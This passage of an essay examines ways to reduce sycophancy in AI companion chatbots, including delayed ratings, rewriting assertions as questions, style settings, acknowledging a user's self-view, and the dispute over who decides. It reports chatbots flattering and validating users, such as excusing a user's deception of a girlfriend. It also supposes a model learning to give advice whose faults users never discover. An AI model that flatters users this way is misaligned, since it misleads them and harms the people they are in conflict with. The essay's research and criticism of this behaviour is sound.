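This worked as an instruction, but nobody has yet shown that it works as a training target. A developer could try it by having one group of raters judge the advice from a third-person account, without knowing which person was the user. A second group could read the user's own message and judge only whether the reply showed that the system understood it. The reward would need to include both scores, because a model trained on the second alone would probably learn to agree with users more often.

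### Later opinions and later outcomes

OpenAI blamed the problems with its April 2025 update partly on too much attention to short-term feedback. The obvious remedy is to ask for feedback later. A month after the conversation about Maya, the developer could show the woman what the chatbot told her and ask whether she is glad it said that. The study of couples trying to change each other supports waiting, because immediate judgements in that study poorly predicted later change.

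None of the studies described so far trained a model on delayed ratings, which would still miss false beliefs that users never discover. Bad advice can even keep users from seeing the evidence that it was bad. If the woman blocks Maya, she may never find out that Maya was ill, and she could still sincerely approve of the advice a month or a year later. A model trained on that approval might learn to give advice whose faults users never discover.

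The developer would also hear from a biased sample, because people who had deleted the app in disgust would be hard to reach.

A developer could measure outcomes, such as users' loneliness or satisfaction with their friends over several weeks, instead of relying on their opinion of the advice. But each result would reflect hundreds of replies, and nobody could tell which ones made the difference. Outcomes therefore work well for comparing two versions of a model before release, but not for scoring single replies.

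Any large company could run such a comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues found a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations in people's satisfaction with their social lives. A trial would need about 390 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and about 6,300 per version for one a quarter as large. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, but it would also have to assign versions at random, keep people from dropping out and wait several weeks. The wait may be the hardest requirement in a business that releases new models so often.

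Somebody must still decide which outcomes to reward. A model rewarded for increasing the time people spend with friends might nag someone who is happy alone to socialize more, or encourage a woman to stay close to a friend who mistreats her.

### Turning assertions into questions

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a way to reduce sycophancy without retraining, which is to phrase prompts as questions. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into matching assertions. They gave the questions and assertions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two AI graders found almost no sycophancy in the replies to questions and considerably more in the replies to assertions. The models were even more sycophantic when the user wrote "I believe" or "I am convinced".

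The researchers then tried turning users' assertions back into questions before the model answered. The table shows their estimates, converted into changes in the odds that a reply would get a higher sycophancy score.

| What happened before the model answered | Change in the odds of a higher score |
|---|---|
| The researchers told it not to be sycophantic | −46% |
| The model rewrote the assertion as a question | −62% |
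| Another model rewrote the assertion and passed on only the question | −81% |

The rewriting clearly worked better than the plain instruction, whose effects are also less predictable. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), telling models not to be sycophantic barely helped one small model and made GPT-4.1 biased against the user. Suppressing sycophancy can also make a model less likely to change its advice when new facts should change it (*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, 2026).

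The typical reply scored only 1 out of 15, so the reductions started from a low level. Dubois and colleagues tested single replies to invented messages and didn't measure whether users liked the replies. They warn that rewriting users' messages could make a model seem less empathetic or subtly change what the user meant.

For a companion, that is a serious drawback. Suppose the woman writes, "I'm convinced Maya doesn't care about me." In the most effective version, the answering model would receive only a question such as "Does Maya care?" It couldn't defer to her conviction because it wouldn't know about it, but it also wouldn't know that she was hurt. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) found that emotional pressure and requests for validation often make models more sycophantic, so the details that bias the verdict are often the ones a model needs to reply kindly. A developer might avoid this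 problem by using the question to reach a verdict, then restoring the original message to write the reply. That would combine the method with Isley and colleagues', and it is easy to test.

### Letting users pick a style

A setting lets people with different tastes use the same model, and even a simple one can have a large effect. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added the words "Be critical" to users' messages, Qwen3-8B took an explicit position on 51% of the harmful statements, up from 16%. But instructions like this one led to more replies that did not engage with the message at all.

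Settings help least the people who most need them, because someone who mistakes agreement for fairness has no reason to change them. The ChatGPT users who wrote instructions against flattery had already noticed it. A user who asks for more warmth may also get a more favourable judgement, as happened when Isley and colleagues told models to be receptive. To prevent this, a developer would have to apply the setting after the model had formed its judgement. The woman could then choose a gentle or brisk companion without changing its judgement of Maya. Some users who ask for warmth may really want agreement, so it is unclear whether users would be satisfied with such a setting.

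### Acknowledging a self-view before disagreeing

Self-verification theory suggests a more specific way to disagree. A blunt reply to the woman might be, "That's not true, people like you. And blocking her is an overreaction." This rejects both her view of herself and her plan, so she has two reasons to conclude that the chatbot hasn't understood.

A companion could instead begin with how she sees herself: "You've come to expect people to tire of you, so a third cancellation must have looked like proof. I don't think it is. I'd ask her what's going on before blocking her." This reply describes her view of herself accurately without endorsing it, then disagrees with her conclusion and her plan. If accuracy makes people feel understood by an AI, as it made them feel understood by partners in the experiment with invented graphs, she should be more willing to listen to this second reply.

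None of the trials described here has tested this with AI. Isley and colleagues came closest by having 200 people compare two replies to a stranger's post. Both said the poster was in the wrong, but one did more to acknowledge the poster's perspective. When the original reply came from a Reddit commenter, people rated the more receptive version 1.50 points higher out of 7. They also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to it, and said they would rather take their own problems to whoever wrote it. Participants who blamed the poster liked it just as much, so people weren't simply siding with the poster.

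When an AI model wrote the original reply, the receptive version scored only 0.13 points higher, probably because the models were already fairly tactful. A developer could expect a gain closer to that smaller figure. The participants were also reading about other people's quarrels, and the replies acknowledged a person's view of one dispute, not a lasting belief about themselves.

The experiment also shows only that people prefer tactful disagreement to blunt disagreement. It doesn't show that they like tactful disagreement as much as agreement, because no reply took the poster's side. Some evidence suggests they don't, since warmth did little to narrow the gap between endorsement and disapproval in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

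A proper test would compare four kinds of reply, which acknowledge or ignore the user's self-view and support or oppose the user's plan. Participants would discuss a real problem of their own. The test would mainly measure whether acknowledgement reduces the approval a chatbot loses by disagreeing. If disagreement lowered approval by 0.6 standard deviations and acknowledgement halved that drop, the study would need about 350 people for each kind of reply, or 1,400 in all.

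The design could backfire, so researchers should measure how users see themselves before the conversation and again a week after it. A user in distress might hear "You've come to expect people to tire of you" as confirmation that people do tire of them. If users left the study more certain of their faults, the design would have failed, even if they liked it.

### The dispute over who decides

Even if a developer could reduce sycophancy with only a modest loss of approval, it would need a reason to give people less agreement than they choose. In its *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, OpenAI said it aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" where this was safe and feasible. Adults spend money and time on comfort in many forms, and few people think a novelist or a masseur should challenge them instead. A woman who has been contradicted at work all day may want an hour of sympathy and know that it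 is only sympathy. Dubois and colleagues want to reduce sycophancy but suggest exceptions for people who explicitly want reassurance.

This argument assumes that people can tell comfort from advice. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that they often can't. In one example from that research, reported by Stanford University (2026), a user asked whether they were wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model attributed the deception to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". A user who takes that for an impartial assessment hasn't chosen comfort over candour. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* adds that flattery changes the person who receives it, so after a year a user's taste for agreement may partly come from the companion.

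Defenders of choice can answer that just over half the people who compared three chatbots side by side still picked the sycophantic one. They can add that if ignorance is the problem, the remedy is to inform people and then respect their decision. But information may not be enough. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot but didn't reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt. Labels would still let people decide whether to use it, which matters if we value the choice itself and not only its results.

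There is also reason to doubt that developers know better than users. OpenAI released its most flattering update after some of its staff had objected. Even careful researchers have trouble establishing who is in the wrong. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, readers thought the poster was not to blame 27% of the time, although the poster was at fault according to both Reddit's top commenter and an AI model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users don't represent all cultures, and they take no position on which reply is best for a person's well-being. A developer who trains a model to challenge people may be imposing one group's morals on everyone else.

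But a developer can't avoid the decision by leaving the model alone. Default models already endorse many people whom human readers blame, because of choices developers made about data, raters and rewards. The copy of Qwen3-8B trained to be neutral still validated people who described harmful plans. Every default influences users, so the poor judgment of developers is a reason to limit and publish their standards, not to keep the present level of agreement.

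The objection on behalf of marginalised users is harder to answer. A trans man whose relatives keep telling him he is mistaken already faces plenty of disagreement, and a chatbot may be the only place where he can speak without having to argue. Some people Hobbs and colleagues surveyed described this kind of need. A method that gives everyone affected a veto could harm him, because the model might simulate disapproving parents and reject any reply that encouraged him to come out.

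People who want models to challenge users can reply that a model can accept what a user says about their identity without endorsing every accusation they make against their family. They can add that people with nobody else to consult have no second opinion to correct a flattering one, although Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that sycophancy affected people with weaker social ties differently. The distinction between identity and accusation is sound, but a clumsily trained model will mostly fail the people who already face the most doubt.

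The case for overriding users is strongest when their choices harm other people. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes a version of this case in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a *Science* commentary published alongside Cheng and colleagues' study. She argues that people are never perfectly attuned to one another and that the resulting friction has value. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction," she told Scientific American for *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. In a passage quoted by Neuroscience News, she writes that developers could in principle optimise AI for people's longer-term development, but that solutions are "unlikely to arise organically from current market incentives".

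In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people whom a chatbot had endorsed were less willing to repair the relationship than people it had criticised, which supports her concern. "Block her" also harms Maya, who never agreed to the conversation, and the woman's autonomy can't justify that harm.

One reply is that friends take sides too, and nobody expects Ruth to consult Maya before sympathising. But Ruth advises a handful of people, while one model can give the same slanted advice to millions. A better reply is that a chatbot can't supply the friction Perry defends, which arises between people who have to live with each other. If the woman's companion argues with her every evening, Maya still doesn't hear from her. Perry's argument is therefore a better case for a companion that encourages the woman to talk to Maya than for one that argues with her on Maya's behalf.

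These arguments point towards dividing the authority. The woman should decide whether she wants advice or only company, how gently the companion speaks to her, and what she does about Maya. The developer should make sure that when the model gives a verdict, the verdict doesn't depend on who is asking. It can check this by having both people describe the same conflict, without claiming to know what is good for either of them. The check should require only that the two replies be compatible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' test requires the model to blame one of them, but a tired woman and her hurt friend may both be blameless.

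When a user's opinion is about herself, there is no opposing party to tell the other side, but a friend can describe the same facts. Suppose the model tells the woman that it does sound as though people tire of her. If her friend Ruth then describes the same three dinners, and the model tells Ruth that the woman is being much too hard on herself, the model has been repeating each user's opinion back to them. The developer can discover this without deciding how the woman ought to see herself.
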